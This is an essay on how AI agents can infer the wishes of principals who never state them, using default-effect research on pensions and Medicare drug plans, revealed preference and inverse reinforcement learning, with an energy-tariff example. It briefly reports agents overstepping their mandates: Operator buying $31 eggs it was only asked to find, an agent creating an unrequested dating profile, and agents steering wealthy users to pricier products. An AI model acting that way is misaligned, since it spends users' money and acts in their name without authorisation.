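# How an AI agent should act for people who never state their preferences

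## The problem of acting for someone who says nothing

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions for a person as well as answering questions. It usually runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, and has access to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a stored payment card. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment, reasons about it with some autonomy and acts toward goals its user has specified. The last part of that definition is difficult to apply because agents now do a good deal that no user specified. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes consumer agents that can compare prices against a user's learned preferences, book travel and pay for it. Some stop for approval before each action and others carry out the whole task unsupervised,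 depending on how the product is set up.

An agent's principal is the person it acts for. A silent principal is one who could have stated a preference on the matter at hand but hasn't. A woman who sends her agent instructions all day about her calendar but never mentions her electricity bill is a silent principal on the bill. She may not even count as a "user" there, because Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, reserve that word for whoever issues the initial request. They grade agents by the role the user keeps, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, though an approver who approves everything is in practice an observer.

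Economists who study principals and agents have long worried mostly that an agent may take advantage of its principal, because it has its own aims and knows things she does not. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) applies this problem to personal AI agents. Software can cause similar trouble without having any aims. In the paper's example, "adversarial delegation", an agent recommends more expensive products to people it infers to be wealthy, though nobody asked it to. Genasci Smith and colleagues would address conflicts of interest by placing a legal duty of loyalty on the companies that build and deploy agents. Even if that duty worked perfectly, a loyal agent would still have no statement from the principal about what she wants.

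"What she wants" can also mean several things, which may differ. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), a philosophical paper on what AI systems should be aligned with, distinguishes a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, and her interest, meaning what is good for her. A preference is the person's own ranking of one thing above another. It is stated if she puts it into words and revealed if someone infers it from her choices. An interest does not depend on her ranking in the same way, so a smoker can prefer to go on smoking and still have an interest in stopping.

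When the principal is silent, the agent has no instructions or expressed intentions to follow, and everything else it could go by has known weaknesses. Many different sets of preferences would explain the same behaviour, and people scale down what they want to fit what they think they can get. An agent that corrects a person's preferences for ignorance or bad reasoning is no longer simply observing her, and the fact that something is in her interest does not settle whether she ought to do it. The 2020 paper predicted that agents would have to act "without explicit instructions or well-formed intentions", mainly because machines might work too fast for anyone to direct them. Agents also lack instructions because people are busy and do not check on them, which has turned out to matter at least as much.

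### How silence differs from an unclear instruction

Researchers have focused much of their work on the gap between what a person tells an agent and what she means. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and gets one with an extremely long layover. The instruction was incomplete, but the agent could learn from it that the traveller wanted to make this trip, cared about the price and wanted the agent to buy the ticket. It only had to infer the traveller's other preferences.

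An instruction also limits what an agent may do. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Wang and colleagues class this as a boundary violation, meaning that the agent did more than the user understood he had delegated. They found such violations in 261 of the 695 incidents they drew from public databases, but because these are reported cases, the count cannot show how common the failure is in use. The purchase was clearly an error because the journalist had asked the agent only to find eggs. When the principal has said nothing, there is no instruction to check the agent's action against.

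The agent has to work out whether the principal wants anything done before it works out what. It cannot assume that she has thought about the options or that she will check the result. Doing nothing is not neutral either, because every decision has a default that takes effect if the principal does nothing, and somebody else has usually chosen that default.

Agents already act for people on little evidence. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each employee was interviewed for less than ten minutes, and after that the agents did not consult them, even to confirm a sale. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees were broadly satisfied. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic considered this an uncannily accurate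 model of his preferences. The agent had judged his taste accurately, but it could not infer from his taste that he wanted a second snowboard, and it could have found out by asking him one question.

The same experiment suggests that a lack of complaints afterwards is weak evidence that an agent served someone well. In two of its four parallel runs, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet people rated the fairness of the deals almost identically, at 4.06 for the weaker model and 4.05 for the stronger, on a scale where 4 is even-handed. The experiment was a pilot, and its participants were volunteers from one company.

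*Hot bots* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, describes the experience of Jack Luo, a computer science student in California. He installed OpenClaw, a widely used agent program, and told his agent to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. The agent made him a profile on a dating site and began screening matches. Luo was looking for love, so this was a correct guess about what he wanted. But he had not asked an agent to look for it, and he did not recognise himself in the profile.

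### A household and its energy tariff

For example, a household's AI agent manages its bills, and the energy contract is about to end. The agent can renew the current tariff, which charges the same price at all hours, or switch to a time-of-use tariff, where the price varies by time of day. Switching saves £150 a year if the household can move enough of its electricity use into the cheap hours, and costs £100 a year more than renewing if it can't. The new contract locks the household in for one year. The agent estimates an 80% chance that the household can shift enough of its use. If nobody acts, the old tariff renews. The householder has never expressed a view on any of this.

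On money alone the sum is short:

0.8 × £150 − 0.2 × £100 = £100 a year in favour of switching.

If *p* is the chance that the household can shift its electricity use, switching has a positive expected gain when 150*p* is greater than 100(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 40%. The 80% figure is invented but plausible. In Ofgem's *Flexibility and Net Zero Survey Findings Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 4,385 consumers for Britain's energy regulator, 57% of households said that they could move electricity use to off-peak hours or already did. An agent that knew only this figure would still expect switching to gain £42.50.

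But the 80% describes only what the household *can* do, not what the householder would like. Suppose she hates having to check the time before she puts a wash on, and would pay £120 a year to avoid it. Then switching leaves her £20 worse off by her own valuation, and the agent should renew. Such people are not rare. When DESNZ (2026), the British government's energy department, asked people who were unlikely to switch to a time-of-use tariff why, 37% said they did not want to think about when to use electricity.

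She may also have a view about who decides. Ofgem asked people how they would feel about a company managing when their heating switches on and off, within conditions they had set themselves, and 72% said they would be uncomfortable. For car charging, 53% said the same, although most people who already had an electric car were comfortable with it. Letting a company control the heating is a bigger step than letting one's own agent pick a tariff, so these figures are only a rough guide to how people would feel about the agent. But a householder could agree that switching was the better deal and still object that nobody had consulted her.

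### Six things her silence can mean

The householder's silence is ambiguous evidence. At least six different situations would produce it, and the agent should act differently in each.

| What lies behind the silence | In this household | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Contentment | She has compared the tariffs and likes the one she has. | Renew. |
| Indifference | She knows about both and would be happy with either. | Choose whichever serves her interests better, here probably the switch, without troubling her. |
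| Inattention | She would have a view, but the renewal notice is sitting unread. | Get the decision in front of her before the deadline. |
| Not knowing of the option | She has never heard of prices that vary by the hour. | Explain the tariff, and only then ask. |
| No formed preference | She knows the tariff exists but has never considered whether she would mind doing laundry at night. | Help her find out, perhaps with a month of night-time washing before she signs anything. |
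| Being unable to choose | She is too ill to deal with it, or the contract is her landlord's. | Find out who has the authority to decide, and meanwhile avoid commitments that are hard to undo. |

Some mistakes about why a householder is silent do much more harm than others. If the agent thinks a contented householder is inattentive, it sends her a message she did not need. If it thinks she is indifferent, it ties her for a year to a tariff she had already turned down. If it thinks a householder is contented when she has never heard of the alternative, she may miss out on £150 every year without anyone noticing. Even the gentle remedies are not interchangeable. A reminder is enough for someone who forgot, but it doesn't help someone who does not know what it is about. Someone with no formed preference will answer a direct question, but she may make up the answer on the spot.

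Most of the six occur in real households. Among people unlikely to switch, Ofgem found that 22% had no particular reason or had not thought about it, and 21% did not know enough about such tariffs or had never heard of them. DESNZ found that 35% of unlikely switchers were happy with their current tariff or provider, and 13% thought switching was too much effort. Among all renters, 23% told DESNZ that the decision was not theirs, compared with 9% of owner-occupiers. People could choose several reasons, so the percentages overlap. Indifference is harder to find. The closest evidence is that 32% of Ofgem's respondents without a time-of-use tariff said they were neither likely nor unlikely to switch, though some of them may have had no view.

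Of those who told Ofgem that they were likely to change tariff, 31% had no particular reason for not having done so yet. An agent with access only to their accounts could not distinguish them from people who had studied the alternatives and rejected them, because in both cases it would see a contract renewing year after year.

The two surveys also differ widely on how many people want to switch at all. DESNZ found that 51% of adults were likely to switch, while Ofgem found that only 17% of those not already on such a tariff were. DESNZ asked what people would do if such a tariff were available to them, while Ofgem asked about the next two years. The samples differ too, but the wording probably accounts for a good part of the gap, which is a reason for an agent to be careful about inferring a settled preference from a single answer.

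### Where the agent can look for evidence

The agent can draw on five sources of guidance. The first is the householder's silence, which is stronger evidence if she clearly saw the choice and let it pass than if she merely stayed with the default, as many people do regardless of what they want. The second is her conduct. Smart-meter readings record how much power she uses in each half hour, and a washing machine that regularly runs at midnight suggests that she would not mind a tariff that rewards running it then. The third is what similar households chose, provided that they resemble hers in the ways that matter. The fourth is her interests, such as a lower bill and a warm house, which the agent can often judge without knowing her preferences and which the law also considers when one person decides for another. The fifth is her answer if the agent asks her. Asking gives the most direct evidence,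 but it takes some of her attention, and people who receive too many requests tend to approve them unread.

A language model given the two tariffs and no information about the household will still name one. Its answer is not evidence of what the householder prefers. An agent that acts on that answer is following its own judgment, and the householder could not tell this from her new contract.

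## What a person's silence shows: evidence from default options

People very often stay with a default, as a householder does when she lets her tariff renew. Economists have studied this behaviour mainly in workplace pensions and health insurance, where employers and governments sometimes change the default and researchers can observe what happens. They usually find a default effect, meaning that the share of people who end up with an option rises when it becomes the default, even though the available choices are the same. If silence reliably showed what people wanted, changing the default would make little difference, because people who disliked the new one would switch.

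The best-known demonstration is Madrian and Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), which studied a large American company that changed how employees joined its 401(k), a retirement savings account to which employers often contribute. Employees at first had to sign up, but the company later began enrolling new employees automatically unless they opted out. Of those hired under the new rule, 86% were saving in the plan, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before the change, even though the earlier group had had longer to sign up. Many of the automatically enrolled savers also kept the company's default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen.

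Laibson, Madrian and Choi reviewed earlier research on other employers' plans and found that automatic enrolment also raised participation there, by between 26 and 91 percentage points. This makes it hard to infer a person's preference from what she ended up with. A worker who would save under one enrolment rule but not the other has shown no settled preference about saving. Someone who would save under either rule gives better evidence of her preference, but an agent normally sees her under only one.

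### Four reasons for staying put

Economists have offered several explanations of default effects, and they differ on how much a person reveals by staying where she is.

One reason a person may stay with a default is that switching takes effort. Let *b* be the value to her of the best option, *d* the value of the default, and *c* the value she places on the time and effort of finding out about the alternatives and switching. She switches only if *b* − *d* is greater than *c*, so staying shows that she expects to gain less than *c* by moving. If switching would take an evening that a householder values at £60, letting her tariff renew shows that she expects to gain less than £60 by switching, not that she likes paying the same price at all hours. Effort at least limits her loss, because she would switch if the default became bad enough.

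Delay is another reason people stay with a default. People with what economists call present bias give extra weight to costs they would bear today. Filling in the form is a nuisance now and the savings come later, so they put it off until tomorrow, when the same reasoning applies. A person who wrongly believes each time that she will do it the next day may stay with a default for years while intending to leave it, and there is no limit to what she can lose.

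A person may also keep a default because she takes it as advice. A new employee can reasonably suppose that her company chose a sensible savings rate. If she keeps it, she shows some trust in whoever set it, but an agent can treat her choice as evidence that the rate suits her only to the extent that the company knew what was good for her and cared about it. A customer who keeps her energy supplier's renewal tariff would therefore give the agent little evidence that the tariff suits her.

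Finally, she may not have thought about the matter at all. In that case her staying put reveals nothing about what she wants.

Experiments can sometimes separate these causes. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as matching 50% of their contributions. After further interventions to separate the explanations, they attributed the effect largely to present bias, which leads people to delay, and to the mental effort of thinking through different savings scenarios. The study covered only one country and one product.

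A more general test is to make the default worse and see whether more people leave it. If people stay because switching takes effort, a worse default should lead more of them to switch. If they stay because they aren't paying attention, about as many will leave as before. A proper test requires assigning people good and bad defaults at random, which few employers would agree to but the American government has done for years.

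### Medicare's randomly assigned drug plans

Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, pays for prescription drugs under Part D through plans run by private insurers. In *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023) studied people on low incomes whose premiums the government subsidises. When one of them turns 65, Medicare picks a plan at random from those the subsidy makes free, writes to tell her which one, and enrols her in it unless she chooses another.

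For these people, the plans cost almost the same but cover different drugs. In 2020 they paid $1.30 for a covered generic drug and $3.90 for a branded one in any plan. Of the nine free plans in New York in 2009, three did not cover the cholesterol drug Lipitor. A member in the wrong plan can switch at the start of any month, and an official website suggests plans that suit her prescriptions.

Only 16% of new members chose a plan for themselves before their cover began, and after five years 45% had made an active choice at least once. The others can't all have been given their favourite plan by luck. Most people had at least five free plans to choose from, so chance would have matched no more than about one in five with their favourite.

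A second natural experiment rules out the possibility that people stayed mainly because they had good reasons to once they had settled in, such as the trouble of getting prescriptions approved again under a new insurer. Each year insurers submit their premiums, and the government then sets the subsidy from the average. Members whom Medicare placed in a plan stay there by default if its premium is below the subsidy. If the premium is above it, Medicare moves them to another plan, again at random, unless they object. Insurers cannot predict the subsidy exactly, so the members of plans priced just above it and just below it are very similar.

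Fewer than 1% of members below the line changed plans, compared with 97% of those above it. Medicare moved nearly all of the members who changed, and active switching rose by only 2.4 percentage points. They could have kept their old plan by paying the difference in premium, which was a few dollars a month, but only 0.5% went back to it during the following year. Members above the line had renewed year after year, just as those below it had, yet almost all of them accepted the change, so a record of renewals is weak evidence that a member prefers the plan.

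Some of these members may have left because their plan was no longer free. To check this, Brot-Goldberg and colleagues looked at members who had chosen the same plans themselves, whom Medicare does not move when the premium rises. Switching also jumped in this group when the plans stopped being free, but the jump could explain at most a quarter of the effect.

The moves harmed people. Drug spending fell by 6.4%, or about $213 a year from an average of $3,329, among people whose default became reassignment. Part of that drop may be harmless substitution of cheaper drugs for more expensive ones, but a 2.1% drop remains even on the extreme assumption that all drugs in a therapeutic class are perfect substitutes.

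How much a person lost depended on which plan she was randomly assigned. A plan's fit was measured by the share of her earlier prescriptions that it covered. Drug spending fell by 12.6% among people whom Medicare assigned to the worst-fitting fifth of the plans available to them, and by 4.3% among everyone else it reassigned. The people in the worst-fitting plans were 1.5 percentage points more likely than the others to make an active choice. The difference should have been much larger if the effort of switching were what kept people in their assigned plans.

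The gap in active choice is wider, at 2.3 points, between the worst-fitting and best-fitting fifths of plans. It stays small even among people whose available plans differed greatly.

| Group | Change in drug spending, worst fit | Change in drug spending, best fit | Made an active choice, worst fit | Made an active choice, best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the main sample | −13.2% | −2.5% | 7.3% | 5.0% |
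| The half whose plans differed most in fit | −24.1% | −0.8% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| The quarter whose plans differed most | −27.1% | +4.8% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| The tenth whose plans differed most | −30.0% | +1.1% | 7.6% | 3.4% |

In the bottom row, people in the worst plans lost nearly a third of their drug spending, and more than 92% of them did nothing about it. They would have noticed the loss at the pharmacy counter without studying the small print. The pattern lasted for at least two years.

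### Why effort is a poor explanation of the Medicare results

Effort could still explain why people stay if switching is trivial for a few and such a burden for the rest that no plan in the draw was bad enough to move them. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues calculated how large that burden would have to be. In the group whose plans differed most, the worst assignment cost a person about $1,112 a year in drugs, and she could have returned to her old plan for at most $72 a year in premiums. If she weighed this up and stayed, avoiding the effort of switching must have been worth more than $1,040 to her. On this reading, avoiding that effort was worth more than $1,040 to 92.4% of people and nothing to 3.4%, with only 4.2% in between. The calculation assumes that people value a dollar's worth of drugs at a dollar. If they value it at less, the implied amounts shrink and become easier to believe, but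 there are still oddly few people between the two extremes.

The researchers then tested the idea another way. If each person's cost of switching stays the same over time, and is either negligible or enormous for almost everyone, then nearly all people should either always choose or never choose, and only about 4% should choose sometimes.

Medicare's rules made it possible to count "sometimes choosers", people who actively choose a plan on one occasion but not on another. When an insurer closes a plan, Medicare reassigns all its members, including those who had chosen it. The researchers could therefore see how each of 32,852 members of 84 closing plans had entered the plan and what they did when it closed. Of these members, 28.3% had originally chosen their plan, and only 25.6% of that group made an active choice the second time. Among members whom Medicare had placed in their plan, 7.7%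 did. So out of every hundred people, about 21 chose only the first time, and between five and six chose only the second time. Together these sometimes choosers made up 26.5% of the sample, more than six times the share expected under the effort explanation.

The researchers estimated from the same data that about two-thirds of the variation in attention came from passing circumstances and one-third from lasting differences between people. Age, sex, race and health accounted for about 3%, so an agent that knew all of these would have had very little idea who was paying attention in a given year. An agent also should not assume that a householder who carefully compared every tariff three years ago has looked at this year's renewal notice, since three-quarters of the Medicare enrollees who had chosen earlier did not choose again.

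Brot-Goldberg and colleagues conclude that people's attention comes and goes for reasons mostly unrelated to what is at stake. They suspect that misunderstanding contributes, because some members may not know that they can switch or that plans cover different drugs. They can't rule out that the effort of choosing deters people, if that effort varies over time, for instance with bouts of fatigue. But people would have to be exhausted enough, often enough, to ignore hundreds of dollars in lost medicine, and an agent could hardly tell that apart from inattention. A more serious limit is that the people studied were poor, 77 years old on average and mostly in imperfect health, so they may find such decisions harder than a typical user of an AI agent would.

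### How far silence should move an agent's belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its principal is in a badly fitting plan, and then sees that she has let the plan continue. The new probability depends on how often people in each situation stay silent:

P(bad fit, given silence) = P(silence, given bad fit) × 0.5 ÷ [P(silence, given bad fit) × 0.5 + P(silence, given good fit) × 0.5]

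In the main Medicare sample 7.3% of people left the worst-fitting plans and 5.0% left the best-fitting ones, so 92.7% and 95.0% stayed:

0.927 ÷ (0.927 + 0.950) = 49.4%.

The agent began at 50% and has learned almost nothing. If it had begun at 70% because the default came from a supplier with its own interests, it would have ended at 69.5%.

Now suppose that the principal does pay attention, and that 60% of attentive people would leave a bad plan while 3% would leave a good one. (These two figures are invented.) Then the same silence gives

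0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.97) = 29%,

which is a substantial change. The agent will rarely know which kind of person it has, but it can put a probability on her having looked. If there is a 10% chance that she considered the matter, and she certainly does nothing otherwise, her silence brings the figure down from 50% to 48.5%. At a 50% chance it comes down to 41.5%. So an agent that wants to learn from silence should mostly try to establish whether she saw the choice. A record that she opened the comparison page and closed it again is worth more than several years of automatic renewals.

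Additional years of silence add little evidence. Even if each Medicare renewal were independent, it would take about 36 silent renewals to bring the probability down to 29%. Renewals are not independent, because some people are persistently passive, so a long silence is partly a sign that the person is passive. Among new members whom the researchers followed for five years, those in worse-fitting plans were not consistently more likely to have made a choice.

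An active choice is better evidence than silence. By the same arithmetic, when a principal opts out, the probability of a bad fit rises from 50% to 59%, about fifteen times the change that silence produces. Her choice also shows which plan she prefers, which silence cannot show.

Misreading silence matters most when an agent keeps a memory. If it renews a householder's flat tariff, receives no complaint and records that she prefers flat tariffs, it has stored its own action as a fact about her. The next year it will treat that record as evidence and become more confident, though she has still never expressed a view.

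### Evidence that people do respond

Medicare is an extreme case, and other research shows people abandoning defaults in large numbers. In *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues studied a retirement plan whose default took 12% of an employee's income, far more than in earlier studies. Twelve months after joining, only 25% of employees had not opted out. So many may have acted because a deduction of that size is visible on every payslip. When three-quarters of people leave a default, the silence of the remaining quarter is better evidence of what they prefer than silence in the Medicare data.

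Many employees also refuse automatic escalation, which raises their savings rate every year unless they object. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, found that in 21 American plans an average of 43% accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Acceptance was higher, at around 60%, among clients of the investment firm Vanguard, where Choi and colleagues think the increases may have been less noticeable. An earlier study had put acceptance at about 85%, but it mostly counted who had opted out before the first increase was due. People often agree to a future change and object when it arrives, so an agent that announces a switch for next spring and hears nothing should not be too sure that it has consent.

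Brot-Goldberg and colleagues cite several laboratory and survey experiments in which people also paid considerably more attention when more money was at stake. They respond that an experiment draws a person's attention to a decision merely by presenting it, which ordinary life does not do. This seems right. An agent that asks a direct question creates conditions closer to those of an experiment, so silence after a question the person has clearly read deserves more weight than silence after a renewal letter.

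Researchers have also disputed how much nudges in general affect choices. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without changing the options or prices. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier et al., 2022) reanalysed the data to account for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and the average fell to 0.04. It left open whether changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, have an effect. Selective publication is very unlikely to explain the Medicare result, an effect of 96 percentage points in official records on hundreds of thousands of people. Still, the critique is a good reason not to assume that every default has such a strong effect.

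#### What happens to savings in the long run

Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, used data from over 100 American retirement plans and a representative British panel. He reproduced the familiar gains from automatic enrolment after 12 months, but found that they had shrunk by 36 months, which earlier researchers had not been able to detect. The average increase in saving was modest. In a 2019 draft, he attributed this to workers offsetting the early gains by saving less later, and predicted a negligible effect on lifetime wealth except among the lowest earners.

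Choi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing 62,430 employees at nine firms who joined in the year after an automatic policy began with 55,937 who joined in the year before. A simple projection from the first year, assuming that 85% accept escalation, gives an increase in saving of 2.6% of income. After accounting for actual escalation, job changes, forfeited employer contributions and withdrawals, they estimated the increase at 0.6%. Nine firms are a small sample, but larger data sets show similar losses.

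Much of the difference comes from employees who were never enrolled automatically. They raised their own contributions over the years and closed a good part of the gap. Many who looked like non-savers in their first year therefore did want to save but had not got round to it. An agent that took their early silence as a preference for spending would have been wrong.

The savers' behaviour is also hard to interpret. Employees cashed out 42% of their balances on leaving a firm, but some of those withdrawals happened by default, because American law lets an employer close an account holding less than $1,000 and pay out the money unless the employee gives other instructions. The withdrawals therefore don't necessarily show that employees had never wanted to save. Reuter, reviewing this literature, adds that people financed some of the extra saving with debt, so the balance can overstate how much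 they chose to put aside.

Choukhmane's results are the strongest evidence that people stay with defaults because switching takes effort. He can explain savers' behavior using a switching cost of about $250, whereas earlier studies needed thousands of dollars. Those estimates were too high because they overlooked that workers who contribute nothing now can make up for it later, and so lose little by waiting. This does not explain why Medicare members were passive, because they could not make up later for a month without a drug. The findings on savers and Medicare members are compatible if people are passive for different reasons in different settings, but an agent has no general rule for telling which reason applies to its principal.

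Even the more favourable case gives little support to reading silence as approval. A cost of $250 is more than the £100 a year that the household in the earlier example could expect to gain by switching tariff. If switching were as much trouble as changing a pension contribution, a sensible householder who preferred the new tariff would still let the old one renew. Replying to an agent is presumably much less trouble, which is another reason to give more weight to silence after a direct question.

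Who stays silent also depends on the default. Goda, Levy and colleagues linked retirement accounts to survey answers in *Who is a Passive Saver Under Opt-in and Auto-Enrollment?* and found that different characteristics predicted who followed the default under opt-in and under auto-enrollment. Financial literacy was an important predictor when employees had to opt in. An agent therefore cannot apply what it has learned about passive people under one default to passive people under another.

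### Setting the default when silence is likely

An agent that expects no answer still has to decide what happens if none comes. Economists have proposed two policies. One is to set the default to the option that suits the person best. Maine does this for its low-income Medicare members, using records of the drugs they take to find a plan that covers those drugs. The other is to make people choose, either by offering no default or by setting one so unattractive that they will not accept it. In 2020 the Trump administration proposed a similar default for the health insurance marketplaces, under which people who did nothing would stay enrolled but lose their subsidies.

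*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, by Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), is the main source of the argument for making people choose. The argument depends on people being passive by mistake. Someone who keeps putting off a decision may stay with a mediocre default indefinitely, whereas a bad one would push her to find what she wants. The argument is strongest where people want very different things, because no single default can then suit many of them.

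Brot-Goldberg and colleagues set out the trade-off in a way that covers both policies. Let *a* be the share of people who make an active choice, and *s* the amount by which that share falls when the default becomes slightly better. The net benefit of improving the default is

(1 − *a*) − *s* × (average of *b* − *d* − *c* among people on the verge of choosing).

The first term is the gain to everyone who stays passive, since they get the better default. The second is the loss to people who would have done better to choose but stay passive because the default improved. The value of the second term depends on why people are passive.

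If people weigh effort correctly, those on the verge of choosing are indifferent, so *b* − *d* equals *c*, the second term is zero, and a better default is always an improvement. If they procrastinate, those on the verge would gain by choosing, so the second term is positive. If *s* is also large, a worse default can leave people better off overall. If they are not paying attention, *s* is zero, and a worse default harms everyone who stays in it without prompting anyone to choose.

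In the Medicare data, if a hundred people had their best-fitting default replaced with their worst, about 93 would stay in it and lose drugs worth almost $400 a year each, or about $37,000 in total. Only two or three more people than before would make a choice of their own. To justify the change, each of these extra choosers would have to gain around $16,000 a year, when the average person's drugs cost about $3,300. Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2021), in an earlier version of the same paper, concluded that people in this market would probably benefit from being steered and that shocking them into a decision would do more harm than good.

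There is dispute about both why people stay passive and how to treat the apparent burden of choosing. *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2015) is among the papers showing that what is best for passive people depends on whether that burden is counted as real or as a mistake. Making a worker fill in a pension form does her some harm if she really finds such forms miserable, but helps her if she only imagines that she will. Her behaviour looks the same in both cases, so observing more of it will not settle the question.

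Requiring people to answer avoids some of the damage of a bad default, because nobody ends up with a poor option just because they didn't notice it. This works well when an employer can hold up a new recruit's paperwork until she ticks a box, but an AI agent seldom has that power. It can ask a householder to choose a tariff, but if she doesn't reply by the deadline, either the contract will renew or the agent will switch it, and both outcomes are defaults. So an agent that asks still needs a sensible plan for what to do if it gets no reply.

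Steering is most attractive when the agent knows what would suit this particular person and she is unlikely to be paying attention. Choosing a drug plan often meets both conditions, since the agent can check her prescriptions against each plan's list of covered drugs. Medicare's alternative was to assign plans at random, which weakens the objection some people make that any such steering is paternalistic. The tariff is harder, because whether it suits the householder depends partly on how much she would mind doing her washing at night. If the agent makes switching the default and she says nothing, it will have learned nothing about how much she would mind.

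## Inferring wants from past choices and surroundings

An agent that learns little from a householder's silence can try to infer what she wants from her past choices and the way she has arranged her house. Economists and computer scientists have both developed theories of how to do this. The basic versions assume that people choose what they want from the options in front of them, which poorly describes someone who has left her renewal notice unread.

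### From choices to preferences

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that an observer could learn a person's preferences from her choices, without asking about her state of mind. If she takes option A when she could have had B, she has revealed that she prefers A. For this to work, she has to be consistent and not take B on another day when A is available. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call revealed preference a partial model because it assumes people have time and knowledge that they lack.

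An agent must make decisions about things that are new to a person, so it needs more than a ranking of the options she has already faced. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each situation, and the software learns behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it, and so for the goal behind her choices. An agent that only copied a householder would run her washing machine at midnight because she does. If it had worked out that she likes low bills and doesn't mind the noise, it could also decide when to run the dishwasher she bought yesterday.

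Real people make mistakes, so most methods assume that the person is "noisily rational". She usually takes the better action, and she slips more often when the difference is small:

P(action) = exp(value of that action) ÷ the sum of exp(value) over all the actions open to her.

Suppose an agent applies this to the tariff and considers two kinds of householder. One doesn't mind washing at night and would gain £100 a year by switching. The other hates watching the clock and would be £20 a year worse off by her own valuation. One unit of value is £50, an invented figure that sets how often people choose the option they value less. The first householder then renews the flat tariff with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e²), or 12%, and the second with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.4), or 60%. If the agent starts out thinking the two kinds equally likely, it will be 83% sure after one renewal that its householder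 hates watching the clock, and 99% sure after three.

That conclusion follows only if she compared the two tariffs every year. If she has a 10% chance of comparing them each year, and the contract otherwise renews automatically, the first householder renews 91% of the time and the second 96%. Three renewals then raise the probability the agent gives to the second from 50% to just 54%. The noise in the standard formula accounts for mistakes in comparing the tariffs, but not for the chance that she never compared them.

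### Options the person never noticed

Economists have tried to fix revealed preference with models of limited consideration. These models distinguish the options available to a person from the ones she considered, and assume that she picks the best of those she considered. If she takes A from a list of A, B and C, we can infer only that she prefers A to whichever of the others she considered.

On its own, this change makes the theory useless, because an observer could explain any choice by supposing that the person noticed no other option. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) therefore adds the restriction that removing an option the person has not noticed does not change which other options she notices.

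This small assumption makes some inferences possible again. Suppose she picks A from the full list, then picks C after somebody removes B. She must have noticed B, since removing an unnoticed option would have changed nothing. She chose A while aware of B, so she prefers A to B. The evidence for this preference is her switch from A to C, which the older theory would have counted as inconsistent.

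The agent might learn how the householder compares the flat and time-of-use tariffs if the supplier withdrew the time-of-use one. If she then switched from the flat tariff to a third, the agent could infer that she had seen the time-of-use tariff and liked it less than the flat one. If she kept renewing the flat tariff, the agent would learn nothing about how she compares the two. Such events are rare in a single household's records, and an agent can't withdraw tariffs to see what she does. The restriction may also fail, for instance if she reads the whole list because it is shorter.

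### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from errors

Better data alone would not solve the problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by two things that nobody can see. Her reward function *R* is what she wants, and her "planner" *p* turns what she wants into action and contains all her biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. Together they produce her policy π, which is what she would do in every possible situation. Even an observer who sees the whole policy has to split it into these two parts, so that *p*(*R*) = π.

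The first result is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. This is true because, for any reward function *R*, there is a planner that ignores *R* and produces the person's policy π. More observation can't help, because the result holds even if the observer knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

The householder who always renews her flat tariff fits at least four descriptions.

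| What she wants | How she acts on it | What a loyal agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| The same price at all hours | Compares the tariffs every year and takes the one she likes | Renew |
| The lowest bill | Leaves renewal notices unopened | Switch, or make sure she hears about it |
| Nothing in particular | Lets any contract run on | Choose whatever serves her interests |
| To be rid of the flat tariff | Reliably picks the option she likes least | Switch |

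Choosing the wrong description could lead to a large loss. Using an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever an agent does, there is some goal for which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible. The agent can't rule out that goal, because a person's behaviour is compatible with any goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour, as a scientist normally would, makes it harder to infer what she wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By this measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In the first, the person wants nothing and just happens to act as she does. In the second, she wants to do exactly what she does and is perfectly rational. In the third, she wants the opposite and is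 perfectly irrational. Every explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, and these three add very little code to a description of it.

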